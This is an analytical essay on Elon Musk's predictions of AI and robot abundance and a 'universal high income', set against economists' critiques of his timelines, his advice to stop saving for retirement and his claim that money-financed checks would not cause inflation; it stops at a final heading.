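# Elon Musk's predictions of AI abundance and "universal high income"

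## 2016 to 2024: from basic income to high income, and the question of meaning

Elon Musk, who heads the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) and humanoid robots will produce enough goods and services for everyone to have what they want, which he calls abundance. Work would become optional, and people would do it only because they liked it. Everyone would have a "universal high income", his name for a universal payment or standard of living far above basic needs, and money would eventually stop mattering. Musk has given no amount for this income, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*, found no details from him on how it would work.

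Musk has a commercial interest in the future he predicts. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, which he wants to account for 80% of the company's value. This commercial interest is a good reason to check his argument rather than trust him as a forecaster. But he has also warned for years that AI could be dangerous, even deadly, which is unusual for someone selling it. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, then launched his own AI company, xAI (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*).

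Musk's prediction builds on an older idea, universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no means test or work requirement. Someone who takes a job keeps the payment and earns wages on top, though the wages will probably be taxed.

### Basic income, 2016 to 2021

Musk at first predicted an ordinary basic income. On 4 November 2016 he told CNBC that "there's a pretty good chance we end up with a universal basic income" because of automation, and that he was not sure what else one would do. *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016) described the payment as enough for basic housing and food "but little more". The idea appealed to Musk because people would have more time for leisure or more interesting work.

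By February 2017, Musk had moved from calling a universal basic income possible to calling it necessary. "I don't think we're going to have a choice," he told a gathering of governments in Dubai, according to the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017). In a longer quotation published by the Basic Income Earth Network (2017), he reasoned that robots would do more and more jobs better than people, output would become extremely high, and almost everything would get very cheap, but the people whose labor nobody needed would still have to get an income from somewhere. He added, "These are not things I wish will happen". His argument in 2017 therefore already included abundance, along with the worry about what people would live for, which he thought much harder to solve than the money.

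At a Tesla event in August 2021, Musk announced a humanoid robot that would "eliminate dangerous, repetitive, and boring tasks". He brought on an actor in a body suit, who danced in place of a prototype. Musk warned that the robot "probably won't work" at first (Morris, 2021, *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*). He also said that physical work would be "a choice", but gave no date.

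Musk argued that day that the economy is at bottom labor and that capital equipment "is just distilled labor", in remarks quoted by the online magazine Inverse. He seems to have meant that workers build the machines, so a robot that can replace workers can also build machines, including more robots, and the number of available humans no longer limits output. This account leaves out land and raw materials, which labor did not create. He concluded that "long term there will need to be universal basic income", then added "But not right now", because the robot did not work.

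A year later, Tesla showed two robot prototypes. A bare one walked slowly across a stage and waved, and three employees wheeled out a more finished one, which also waved. Musk spoke of a potential hundredfold gain in economic output and said the limit was unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022) also noted his habit of missing deadlines, including for self-driving cars. That record is more reason to doubt his timing than the direction of his forecast, and up to this point he had mostly avoided giving dates.

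### "Universal high income", 2023 and 2024

Musk introduced the new phrase in London on 2 November 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, after a summit on AI safety. Musk said AI would be able to do everything and there would come a point "where no job is needed". He then said, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income". His only explanation was that everyone would have access to the technology, which would make it an equalizer. In the same conversation, he compared AI to a magic genie and noted that stories about wishes usually end badly.

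In May 2024, Musk spoke by video link to VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He said that in a "benign scenario" probably nobody would have a job, everyone would have a universal high income, and there would be no shortage of goods or services (Pringle, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*). He thought this scenario "probably 80% likely". He did not say when it would happen, but in 2025 he gave dates for work becoming optional.

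At VivaTech, Musk said little about the other 20%, only that in the negative scenario "all bets are off" and "we're in deep trouble" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs*). He had been blunter two months earlier, at the Abundance Summit in March 2024, where he said of AI that there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and put that chance at about 10% or 20% (The Hans India, *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*). *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) notes that he repeated the range in Riyadh in October, while raising billions for xAI. Musk did not connect the figures himself, but they are consistent, and the natural reading is that the other 20% is mostly catastrophe.

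These are gut estimates, and he showed no method behind them. The bigger problem is that he divides the future into two outcomes: either AI goes well and everybody is rich, or it goes badly and humanity is in deep trouble. That leaves almost no room for a world in which the machines work as promised, nobody dies, and most of the gains go to the people who own the machines. Most of the economists who answer Musk are worried about that world, and an 80% chance of "benign" AI doesn't measure how likely it is.

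### Is a high income just a large basic income?

Within days of the Sunak talk, McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, pointed out that Musk had not said how universal high income differs from universal basic income (UBI). They suspected he had changed his mind. As late as 2018 he had written that a universal income "will be necessary over time" if AI took over most jobs. A few weeks before the talk, the investor Marc Andreessen had argued in a manifesto that UBI would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Musk may have had this in mind, but that is a guess. If he did, the new name is a poor reply, because Andreessen's complaint is that people are meant to be useful, and a higher income would not make them more so.

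Karl Widerquist, who has argued for UBI for decades, calls universal high income "little more than a rebranding" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), a response to Musk's later proposal for federal checks. He argues that a UBI is "basic" because it sets the lowest income anyone can have, which is now zero, and people keep their other earnings on top of it. A payment of $100,000 a year would still be basic in this sense. Widerquist adds that he and other advocates have always wanted the highest UBI an economy can sustain and never felt that a bigger one needed a different name.

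Widerquist grants that Musk has a point if "basic" means "just enough for basic needs", because a high income is then something different. Many people use the word that way. The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, for example, define a UBI as a transfer that lets recipients meet their basic needs (Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*). On that usage, Musk's claim is about the amount of the income, which he has never specified.

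Widerquist seems right about the policy, but the more interesting change is in what Musk meant by "income". In 2017 he wanted a payment and expected prices to collapse. Those premises already implied a high standard of living, because even a modest payment buys a great deal when almost everything is very cheap. By 2023 and 2024 he was talking less about payments than about access, saying that the AI and the robots "will provide any goods and services you want". Someone who gets goods directly from robots has a high standard of living but no UBI, which is cash by definition. Through the end of 2024 Musk left open which he meant. The two raise different problems, since someone has to fund a cash payment, while direct access requires somebody to own the robots and let everyone else use them.

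### What would people live for?

Musk has been more consistent about meaning than about money. In Dubai in 2017, he asked of people whose labor nobody needs, "Do you feel useless?" Sunak raised the matter in 2023, when he said he believed that work gives people meaning and asked where they would find drive and purpose without it. Musk joked about burning the 3 a.m. oil on a project when he could just wait for the AI to do it. *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk* (Forrest, 2023) treated the exchange as a clash. At VivaTech, Musk made meaning the central question of the good scenario, asking that if machines can "do everything better than you, does your life have meaning?"

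His answer there was tentative. He said the brain has a limbic system, which supplies instincts and feelings, and a cortex, which thinks, plans and constantly tries to make the limbic system happy. He suggested that AI might become a further layer, working to please the cortex so that the cortex can please the limbic system, and said, "Maybe we are what gives the AI meaning or purpose."

This gives humanity a job of sorts, as the source of wants, but it does little for an individual. Being one of eight billion people whose wishes a machine serves is very different from having something to do that matters to somebody. The question is also slightly misdirected, because nearly everyone alive is already worse than somebody else at everything they do, and few people conclude that their lives are pointless. Being outperformed by a machine may hurt, but the deeper fear is of not being needed by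 anyone.

Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at the UCL Policy Lab in London, takes up that fear in Arab News' *Silicon Valley socialism invites skepticism*. She argues that a monthly payment, however generous, is "no proxy for a meaningful life", because work is how people contribute and how they prove to themselves and others that they matter. Without it, she expects people to become well-fed, well-entertained spectators who have lost the dignity of "caring for others and being needed". She wants to spend a good part of the wealth from AI on care, education, the arts and local democracy, so that people still have ways to contribute, but she does not want invented jobs. Much of what she lists is already done unpaid in families and neighborhoods, which suggests that she objects to treating the payment as a complete answer more than to a world with fewer jobs.

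Replying to Musk in Rogelberg's article, Korinek cited a long-running Harvard study, begun in 1938, which found that people draw satisfaction from meaningful relationships. He said that most of those relationships now come from work, and that later generations would have to form them some other way. The Harvard finding supports the importance of relationships, but the claim that most of them come from work is a remark in an interview, and "most" looks strong for anyone with a family.

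His paper with Juelfs is more careful, and it has a model. A person's well-being there is the sum of three terms:

u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ) + x(αℓ)

Here c is consumption, c₀ is the minimum needed to survive, ℓ is the share of time spent working, and α measures what the person gets from an hour of work besides the wage, such as structure, identity and purpose. (For an unpleasant job α is negative.) As machines make society richer, extra consumption matters less and less, and the wage stops being a reason to work. Most people are then better off quitting. But if α·x′(0) is greater than v′(1), the first hour of work is worth more in purpose than the leisure it replaces, and the person should keep working even at a wage of zero. The model therefore allows for the optional work Musk predicts, done by people who meet this condition.

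Korinek and Juelfs also ask whether a payment can replace a job, by working out how much extra consumption would leave someone exactly as well off without the job as with it. The amount is less than the wage for people who dislike or merely tolerate their work and more than the wage for people who love it, though for some of them no sum is enough. They suspect that the first group is large, since a Gallup survey found nearly 85% of employees worldwide not engaged or actively disengaged at work. That inference may be too quick, because a bored employee can still depend on the job for a reason to get up. The paper also allows for people who misjudge what work does for them, such as a lonely person who lets the days drift by and would be happier with a regular schedule. A workaholic who would be happier at home makes the opposite mistake. Work also affects other people, both for the better,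 through social ties and political stability, and for the worse, through traffic and the race for status.

Korinek and Juelfs think that, in the long run, governments should not keep people in jobs. They doubt that a society could agree on which of these effects count, and they expect that it could find better ways to supply the good ones. Their best evidence is a comparison between unemployment and retirement. Losing a job tends to damage health, friendships, family life and even the schooling of the worker's children, while retirement on average makes people happier. Neither group works, so the difference must lie partly in the customs around retirement and the story people tell about it, which is that retirees have earned their rest. Korinek and Juelfs propose telling the same story about humanity as a whole, which has finished its economic task and may now retire, and they admit that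 it could take a new generation to believe it. The argument is weaker for a twenty-year-old in Musk's future, who would be retiring without the decades of work that a retiree remembers.

### Paid work against equal cash

Unemployed people are often poorer and sometimes were unhappy before they lost their jobs, so simply comparing them with employed people cannot separate the effect of working from the effect of being paid. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the two with an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, where formal employment is illegal for refugees. They recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, none of whom had worked in the previous two weeks. They randomly assigned each of 149 camp blocks, with five participants per block, to one of three groups for eight weeks.

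| Group | Blocks | Weekly pay | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka (about $0.60) | a five-minute survey |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka (about $5.30) | the same survey |
| Work | 83 | 450 taka on average | the survey, plus about three days of work |

The workers walked through their block four times a day and ticked off on picture sheets what fifteen neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours. The researchers estimated that the money, 450 taka, at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

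Work raised well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group, on an index that combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. The same money without work raised it by 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. Cash alone did significantly improve life satisfaction.

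When the eight weeks were up, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70% would do it for nothing, and 55% turned down 200 taka for a short survey in order to work unpaid. (The abstract puts the share willing to forgo cash at 66%, which does not match the body of the paper.)

Hussam and colleagues could not determine why work helped, because they did not randomize most features of the job, but their suggestive evidence fits Hertz's explanation better than Korinek's. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients. The notable differences were in how valuable people felt to their families. Men rated themselves higher when they worked and lower when they only received cash, while women rated themselves higher in both cases.

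The experiment offers limited but useful evidence about Musk's prediction. It shows that for some people an equal payment does not replace a job, even when they are poor enough to need every taka. This may not apply to a rich society, and the researchers themselves warn against extrapolating. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing, 78% of them screened as depressed, and they had little else to do. The job was part-time, with a lenient employer, and 450 taka a week is far from a high income.

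The most important difference between the camp and Musk's future is in status. A man in the camp who received cash without work still lived among people who expected him to be the breadwinner. Where nobody has a job, that shame might fade, as it does for retirees. It might also turn into something worse, because the refugees believed that aid organizations needed their tally sheets, whereas a worker in Musk's future would know that a robot could do the job better.

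The researchers point out that the refugees could have organized a similar activity for themselves at any time but had not. They infer that much of the task's value came from doing it for an employer. If that is also true in rich countries, people who work only as a hobby may still miss having somebody who wants the work done.

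## September 2025 to March 2026: humanoid robots, optional work and the end of saving

At the start of September 2025, Tesla made abundance its official goal. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) promises "sustainable abundance" from electric vehicles, batteries and Optimus, and its first guiding principle is "Growth is infinite". Optimus is meant "to give people back more time to do what they love" by taking over monotonous or dangerous work. The plan contains no dates or quantities, and all it says about who gets the proceeds is the phrase "economic growth shared by all". It also credits earlier inventions with "creating more jobs", which seems at odds with Musk's prediction that nobody will need a job. According to Axios' *Musk* (2025), Musk acknowledged the lack of specifics and said more would follow.

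In November, Musk said that Optimus would end poverty, that one robot would do five times as much work in a year as a person, and that robots could multiply economic output by 10 or even 100. The factor of five seems to come from working hours. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so a robot that never stopped would work nearly five times as many. This estimate assumes that the robot is as fast as a person and loses almost no time to charging or repairs.

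Musk gave his first date for optional work the same month, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. He said work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, "like playing sports or a video game". He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people do because they like it, even though buying vegetables is easier. He also cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines provide for everyone and money doesn't exist. He guessed that "if you go out long enough", and if AI and robotics keep improving, "money will stop being relevant" (quoted in Rogelberg).

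On the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast at the end of November, Musk explained why he thought money would disappear. He called it a "database for labor allocation", meaning that it tracks who can call on whose work. He also said that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis". Pringle (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* that the debt then stood above $38 trillion and that interest on it had cost $1.22 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Faster growth would make the debt easier to service because tax revenue would grow with the economy. But Musk also expected prices to fall within about three years, which would make a debt fixed in dollars harder to service.

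In January 2026, Musk said on the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast that people did not need to save for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, because it wouldn't matter. He also predicted that his robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade. At the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, he said that robots would eventually outnumber people and that Tesla would probably be selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027.

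### The argument step by step

Musk never set the whole argument out in one place, but his remarks over these months fit together:

1. AI will soon do any mental work better than people can.
2. A humanoid robot running that AI can do any physical work.
3. Robots work around the clock and, as he argued in 2021, can build more robots.
4. Output therefore grows 10 or 100 times larger.
5. With that much output, everyone can have what they want without a job.
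6. Money exists to allocate labor, so when nobody's labor is needed, money loses its purpose, and so does saving it.

This argument includes no way for the goods to get from the owners of the robots to everyone else. The problem does not arise in the Culture novels because nobody in them owns the machines.

### How fast the economy would have to grow

Musk gave the size of the increase in output and the dates for optional work on different occasions. Together they imply a yearly growth rate of M^(1/T) − 1, where M is the factor by which output has to multiply and T is the number of years.

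| Increase in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 26% a year | 12% a year |
| 100 times | 58% a year | 26% a year |

The US economy tends to grow about 2% a year. At that rate, output grows by about half in 20 years and takes 116 years to grow tenfold. China grew about 10% a year for three decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had and moving farm workers into factories. No economy at the technological frontier has come close to the 12% a year needed for tenfold growth in 20 years.

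Work could become optional with much less growth than this, at least in rich countries. The United States already produces more than $80,000 per person per year, which would be a comfortable income for most people if it were shared evenly. But most of this output needs workers, so it would not exist if they all stayed home. Whether work can become optional in America therefore depends more on how much production can run without people than on the growth rate. Growth matters more for ending poverty worldwide, because world output per person is roughly a sixth of the American figure. Closing that gap in 20 years would take more than 9% growth a year.

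The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* argues that work can become optional only if output per person is high enough for the median person to live well without a job, a reliable mechanism distributes that output, and institutions are stable enough that people can count on the income for years. According to the article, none of these conditions is close to being met, and replacing the world's power grids, factories and vehicle fleets would take many decades, however fast software improves.

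### Why more intelligence may not be enough

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that full automation is the future of labor but doubts his timeline. She told Rogelberg that AI is quickly getting cheap while robots remain expensive and highly specialized. She said people have been building machines at scale since the industrial revolution, and progress in such an old technology tends to get harder, a pattern economists call diminishing returns.

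She and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording turned this contrast into a model in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025). The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, each with its own labor and capital. Computer scientists tend to assume that the whole economy will grow as fast as AI does, and economists tend to treat AI as ordinary capital. Kording and Marinescu think both groups overlook the difference in speed between the two sectors. *Intelligence saturation* estimates that the price of running a language model halves about every six months. If that continued for ten years, the price would fall by a factor of about a million. Nobody expects a similar fall in the price of trucks or robot arms.

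What happens next depends on how well intelligence can stand in for physical capacity. If it is a poor substitute, the benefit of adding more of it shrinks, which they call intelligence saturation. A simple formula of this type shows the effect (the numbers are for illustration and are not theirs):

Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

Y is output, P is physical capacity and I is intelligence, and all start at 1. With physical capacity fixed, doubling intelligence raises output by a third, multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%, and unlimited intelligence only doubles output. An architect who can design a thousand houses a day still needs people to build them. For output to rise tenfold in this example, physical capacity has to grow at least fivefold, no matter how clever the AI becomes.

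Musk's answer to this is Optimus. A cheap general-purpose robot would raise physical capacity as well, and because its software would improve along with AI, two centuries of experience with machines that lacked AI may be a poor guide. So he and Marinescu disagree mostly about how soon anyone can mass-produce working robots. In the meantime, Marinescu's model suggests that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

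### Optimus at the end of 2026

Tesla built several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026, up from a few dozen a week in the second quarter, according to reporting by The Information summarized in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The robots do little useful work so far. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. The ones in its factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on specifically programmed tasks. They are not yet the version Tesla plans to sell.

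In October, Tesla started early production on a new line in Fremont, California, with a planned capacity of one million robots a year. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported that Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Deliveries to other companies should begin around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. Before then Tesla has to improve the AI and the hands, and make the robot durable enough not to wear out after a month (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike skin they don't heal.

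Tesla also lacks training data for its robots. Its cars record how people drive, but it has no comparable fleet of robots recording tasks such as folding a shirt. Musk wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and let them practice in an "Optimus Academy", a process he compared to raising a toddler (Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Much of the early output will therefore be used for training.

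Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus production, orders or revenue (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 2026). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that "a very useful robot" made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027 and that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. He also said that today's chip suppliers could not make enough chips for Optimus at scale. Tesla's own chip factory is due to reach volume production in late 2028 (Modern Robotics, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026), so even on Tesla's schedule, Optimus would reach high volumes later than the date Musk gave for a useful robot.

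Musk's date for sales to the public has barely moved since Davos, which is better than his usual record. His production forecasts have done worse. He predicted 5,000 robots for 2025, a target Tesla probably missed, according to Techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Lambert judges XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics to be at least as far along as Tesla, so Musk's prediction could come true without Tesla. But Lambert notes that these companies face the same problems.

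The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If each robot really did the work of five people, 700 million robots could do the work of them all. The Fremont line would need 700 years at full capacity to build that many. If a second plant in Texas added the ten million a year that Tesla eventually wants from it, the two plants together would need 64 years.

Musk would rightly reply that production grows. Suppose Tesla makes 26,000 robots in the first year, about 500 a week, and doubles its output every year. If none of the robots wore out, the total would pass 700 million in the fifteenth year, within his window of 10 to 20 years. In that year alone, Tesla would have to make more than 400 million robots, over 200 times the number of cars it now delivers in a year. The timetable is possible on paper, but only if a robot worth mass-producing exists very soon.

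### Mental work is moving much faster

Progress on computer work has been far quicker. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months.

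This is strong evidence for the first step in Musk's argument, that AI will do people's mental work. It isn't evidence about physical work, because every project in the index can be done remotely on a computer. It also doesn't mean that AI can replace 41% of remote workers. Freelancers are given a brief and deliver a file, but much of an ordinary job is finding out what needs doing and dealing with the people who want it done.

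The jump makes some well-known skeptical findings look dated. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found that the American labor market had "not experienced a discernible disruption" since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That was fair for those three years, but the best AI agent of the time failed at more than 97% of the projects in the index. The finding shows that weak agents did not disrupt employment, but it doesn't establish what effect stronger ones will have.

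The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate also looks dated. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take on in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of 14.4%. Both inputs rested on studies of much weaker systems, and 4.6% looks far too low now that a model completes two fifths of professional freelance projects. The method is still a useful check on Musk's predictions because it shows that large gains require AI to take over a large share of all tasks, many of them physical, and make them much cheaper.

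The evidence since 2025 therefore fits Marinescu's account rather well. AI has improved faster than most skeptics expected, while robots still have limited dexterity. Companies also take time to change how they work, so even Musk's prediction about mental work may come true later in the job market than on benchmarks.

### Should anyone stop saving?

Musk's advice on retirement is the part of his prediction that people could act on now, and it is bad advice. Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, calls herself an AI optimist and owns shares in an index fund, so she profits if AI makes the economy grow. But in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, she counts "suspending the basic laws of economics" among the things AI cannot do and advises people to keep saving.

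Saving is partly insurance against Musk being wrong. For example, someone who earns 100 a year could save 10 of it for 20 years, at a return of 4% above inflation, before a 20-year retirement on a public pension of 40. The savings would raise retirement income from 40 to about 62. If the savings would be worthless in the future Musk predicts, and a 1% change in income matters equally at every income level (logarithmic utility), this person should keep saving unless at least 76% sure of his prediction. For someone more cautious, whose well-being is measured by −1/income, the threshold is 87%.

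Musk's 2024 estimate of 80% falls between the two, but that was the chance that AI would go well at all. Someone who stops saving also needs the abundance to arrive before they retire and to reach them personally. Both conditions lower the odds, so by Musk's own numbers it still makes sense to save.

Another possibility is that the machines work but the gains go mainly to their owners. A worker without savings would then have neither a wage nor a claim on the robots' output, while someone with an index fund would own a small share of the companies that profited. Savings would be worth more than they are today, the opposite of what Musk told people to expect.

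### Would money stop mattering?

Calling money a database for allocating labor describes only one of its functions. Wages steer people toward work that others will pay for, and money would lose that function if machines did all the work. But prices also allocate everything else that people compete for. The Daily Economy argues that they would still have to, because people want different things, they care whether they get them now or later, and some goods are limited by nature, such as a desirable neighborhood, a place at an exclusive school or political influence.

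Timing matters most during the transition, while robots are still scarce. If Tesla has 20,000 useful robots to sell in 2028 and ten million households want one, there has to be some way to choose who goes first. A lottery, a waiting list or a government office could do it, but Tesla will presumably ration them by price. Access to robots would then depend on money until they become plentiful, even if they eventually make money irrelevant, as Musk predicts.

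The Daily Economy goes too far when it argues that a world without meaningful money would violate the core assumptions of economics. Money can matter much less without disappearing. Few people in rich countries think about the price of a glass of tap water, although somebody still pays for the pipes. People might think as little about the price of food, clothing and routine medical care if robots made them cheap enough. The article itself allows that capital income and public transfers could replace wages as the main way people get goods. That would be an enormous change, close to the "universal high income" that Musk describes. But that income would still be money, and people would need it to buy whatever robots could not make plentiful.

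## April to August 2026: government checks and the claim that they would not cause inflation

On 17 April 2026, Musk turned his prediction into a policy proposal. He wrote on X that universal high income, paid through "checks issued by the Federal government", was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He said this would not cause inflation because the output of AI and robots would grow far more than the money supply. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the post had more than 32 million views within hours. Musk had left open since 2023 whether the income would be cash. He now specified that it would be, but still gave no amount.

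In a follow-up post, he wrote that if machines massively increase output, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation" (quoted in Statement's *Can AI Really Bring Back Cheap Money?*). Disinflation is a slower rise in prices, which is usually welcome when inflation is too high. Musk presumably meant deflation, the word he used in July, which is a fall in the general price level.

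In a July interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, Musk predicted that "money won't matter in 2036" (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). Eight months earlier he had said only that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough". She asked what people without jobs would live on, and whether higher taxes on capital would have to pay for it. Musk answered that the Treasury "should just simply issue people checks". When she objected that this would cause inflation, he said that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". If output rose by 1,000%, he argued, the government could create money "in the database", and prices would still fall as long as money grew more slowly than output.

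### The quantity equation

Musk's argument is a version of what economists call the quantity equation:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services, P is the price level and Y is real output. Both sides measure total spending in a year. The equation is true by definition, because V is whatever number makes the two sides equal. Predicting anything with it therefore requires an assumption about V.

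Rearranged, it gives P = MV/Y. Musk's ratio of money to goods is M/Y, so he leaves out V. His ratio also describes the price level, whereas inflation is the rate at which the price level changes. In yearly growth rates, with small letters for the growth of each quantity and π for inflation, the equation becomes:

1 + π = (1 + m)(1 + v) / (1 + y)

For small changes, inflation is roughly the growth rate of money plus the growth rate of velocity (how often money is spent) minus the growth rate of output. If velocity stays constant, Musk is right that prices are stable when money grows as fast as output and fall when it grows more slowly.

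In Musk's example, output rises 1,000%, to eleven times its starting level, which over ten years means growth of about 27% a year. With V constant, the money supply could also grow elevenfold without any inflation. M2, the usual broad measure of US money, consists mostly of cash, bank deposits and retail money market funds. It stood at $23.5 trillion in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. If the government created all the new money and divided it among 340 million people, each would get about $18,800 in the first year and about $162,000 in the tenth, at stable prices. The tenth-year payment would be a high income by most standards, so Musk's argument works on its own assumptions.

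The result is very different in today's economy. Paying 340 million people $1,000 a month would cost $4.08 trillion a year. If the government paid it with new money, M2 would grow by 17.3% in the first year. With output growing 2% and V constant, prices would rise by about 15%. Inflation would gradually slow, because the same payment would add a smaller percentage to the money supply each year. But after ten years prices would be 2.2 times as high, and the $1,000 would buy what $446 buys now.

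The table shows the largest monthly payment per person that new money could fund in the first year with stable prices, assuming that V stays constant and there is no other source of new money.

| Growth of output in the year | Monthly payment |
|---|---|
| 2% | $115 |
| 10% | $577 |
| 17.3% | $1,000 |
| 27.1% | $1,563 |

Even $115 is too high, because banks also create new money, in the form of deposits, when they lend. M2 grew 5.9% in the year to October 2026 without any checks.

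### Which comes first, the output or the checks?

The checks would cause inflation unless output had already grown enough to match them. A cautious government could wait for prices to start falling, then begin with a small payment and raise it as output grew. Karl Widerquist, the basic-income advocate, thinks the government would need taxes as well. He says it is possible that the checks would not cause inflation, but calls the claim "wishful thinking" and expects that governments would at some point have to restrain spending by wealthier people.

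Waiting is a problem because people may lose their jobs before output rises. When a company replaces its call center with AI, it answers the same number of calls with fewer people. Its costs fall, but the economy has no more goods and services, and the former staff need an income immediately. The people Musk wants to help would therefore need checks when the checks are most likely to raise prices.

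The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* asks why anyone would send out checks if money doesn't matter. The institute, which promotes the free-market Austrian School of economics, also gives the likely answer, which is that the checks are for the transition. Musk told Beddoes much the same thing, that "between now and then you'll need money, sure". This removes the contradiction, but it means the checks would go out before abundance arrives, when his argument about inflation is weakest.

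Expectations of abundance can raise prices even if the government sends no checks. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argue that households who expect AI to make them richer spend more now, and businesses invest more now, so demand exceeds supply until the extra output exists (Fortune, 2026). Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has similarly said that the extra demand raises prices immediately, while the productivity gains come later and are uncertain (Statement).

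So far the American data look more like this than like Musk's forecast. In November 2026, consumer spending before adjusting for inflation was up 6.2% from a year earlier. The economist Lars Christensen (2026), in *The Greenspan rule is still telling the Fed to hike*, estimates that about 4.5% would be consistent with 2% inflation. He notes that markets expect spending to slow. Still, it is a bad idea to start paying people with new money when demand is already growing too fast.

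### People can change how fast they spend

Both examples assume a constant V. The Mises Institute's best objection is that the value of money also depends on how much of it people want to hold. If they keep more of each check in the bank, V falls and prices rise less, or even drop. If they want to get rid of their money, V rises and prices go up faster than the money supply.

The 15% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. The Institute for New Economic Thinking studied episodes of rapid money growth in 47 countries that produce 91% of the world's output, and found that high inflation did not follow most of these episodes. But the effect on inflation depends a lot on how the new money enters the economy. When a central bank buys bonds, investors swap one asset for another and may not want to spend more, whereas a government check makes its recipients richer, and many of them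 would spend the money on bills.

The United States has tried something close to this. The money supply (M2) grew by about a quarter in the first year of the pandemic, while the government sent most households several rounds of checks. People saved much of the money at first and inflation stayed low, but it reached 9% by June 2022. The checks account for only part of that, since supply problems and the war in Ukraine also raised prices. The economist John Cochrane explains the same inflation with the fiscal theory of the price level, in which prices depend on whether people expect future taxes to cover the government's debts. That theory also counts against Musk's claim, since he proposes checks with no taxes to cover them.

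Musk's prediction could itself raise V. Someone who believed that dollars would be useless in 2036 would want to spend them before then. If enough people believed this, their spending would push up prices now.

Individual prices can also change a lot while the average stays stable, so people living on the checks could face higher rent even if average inflation were zero. Peter Earle argues in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that new money reaches some markets before others, and that AI may make digital services much cheaper without adding any land in Manhattan. Ibrahima Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's reasoning for goods whose supply can expand but also makes an exception for land.

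### Is deflation the real danger?

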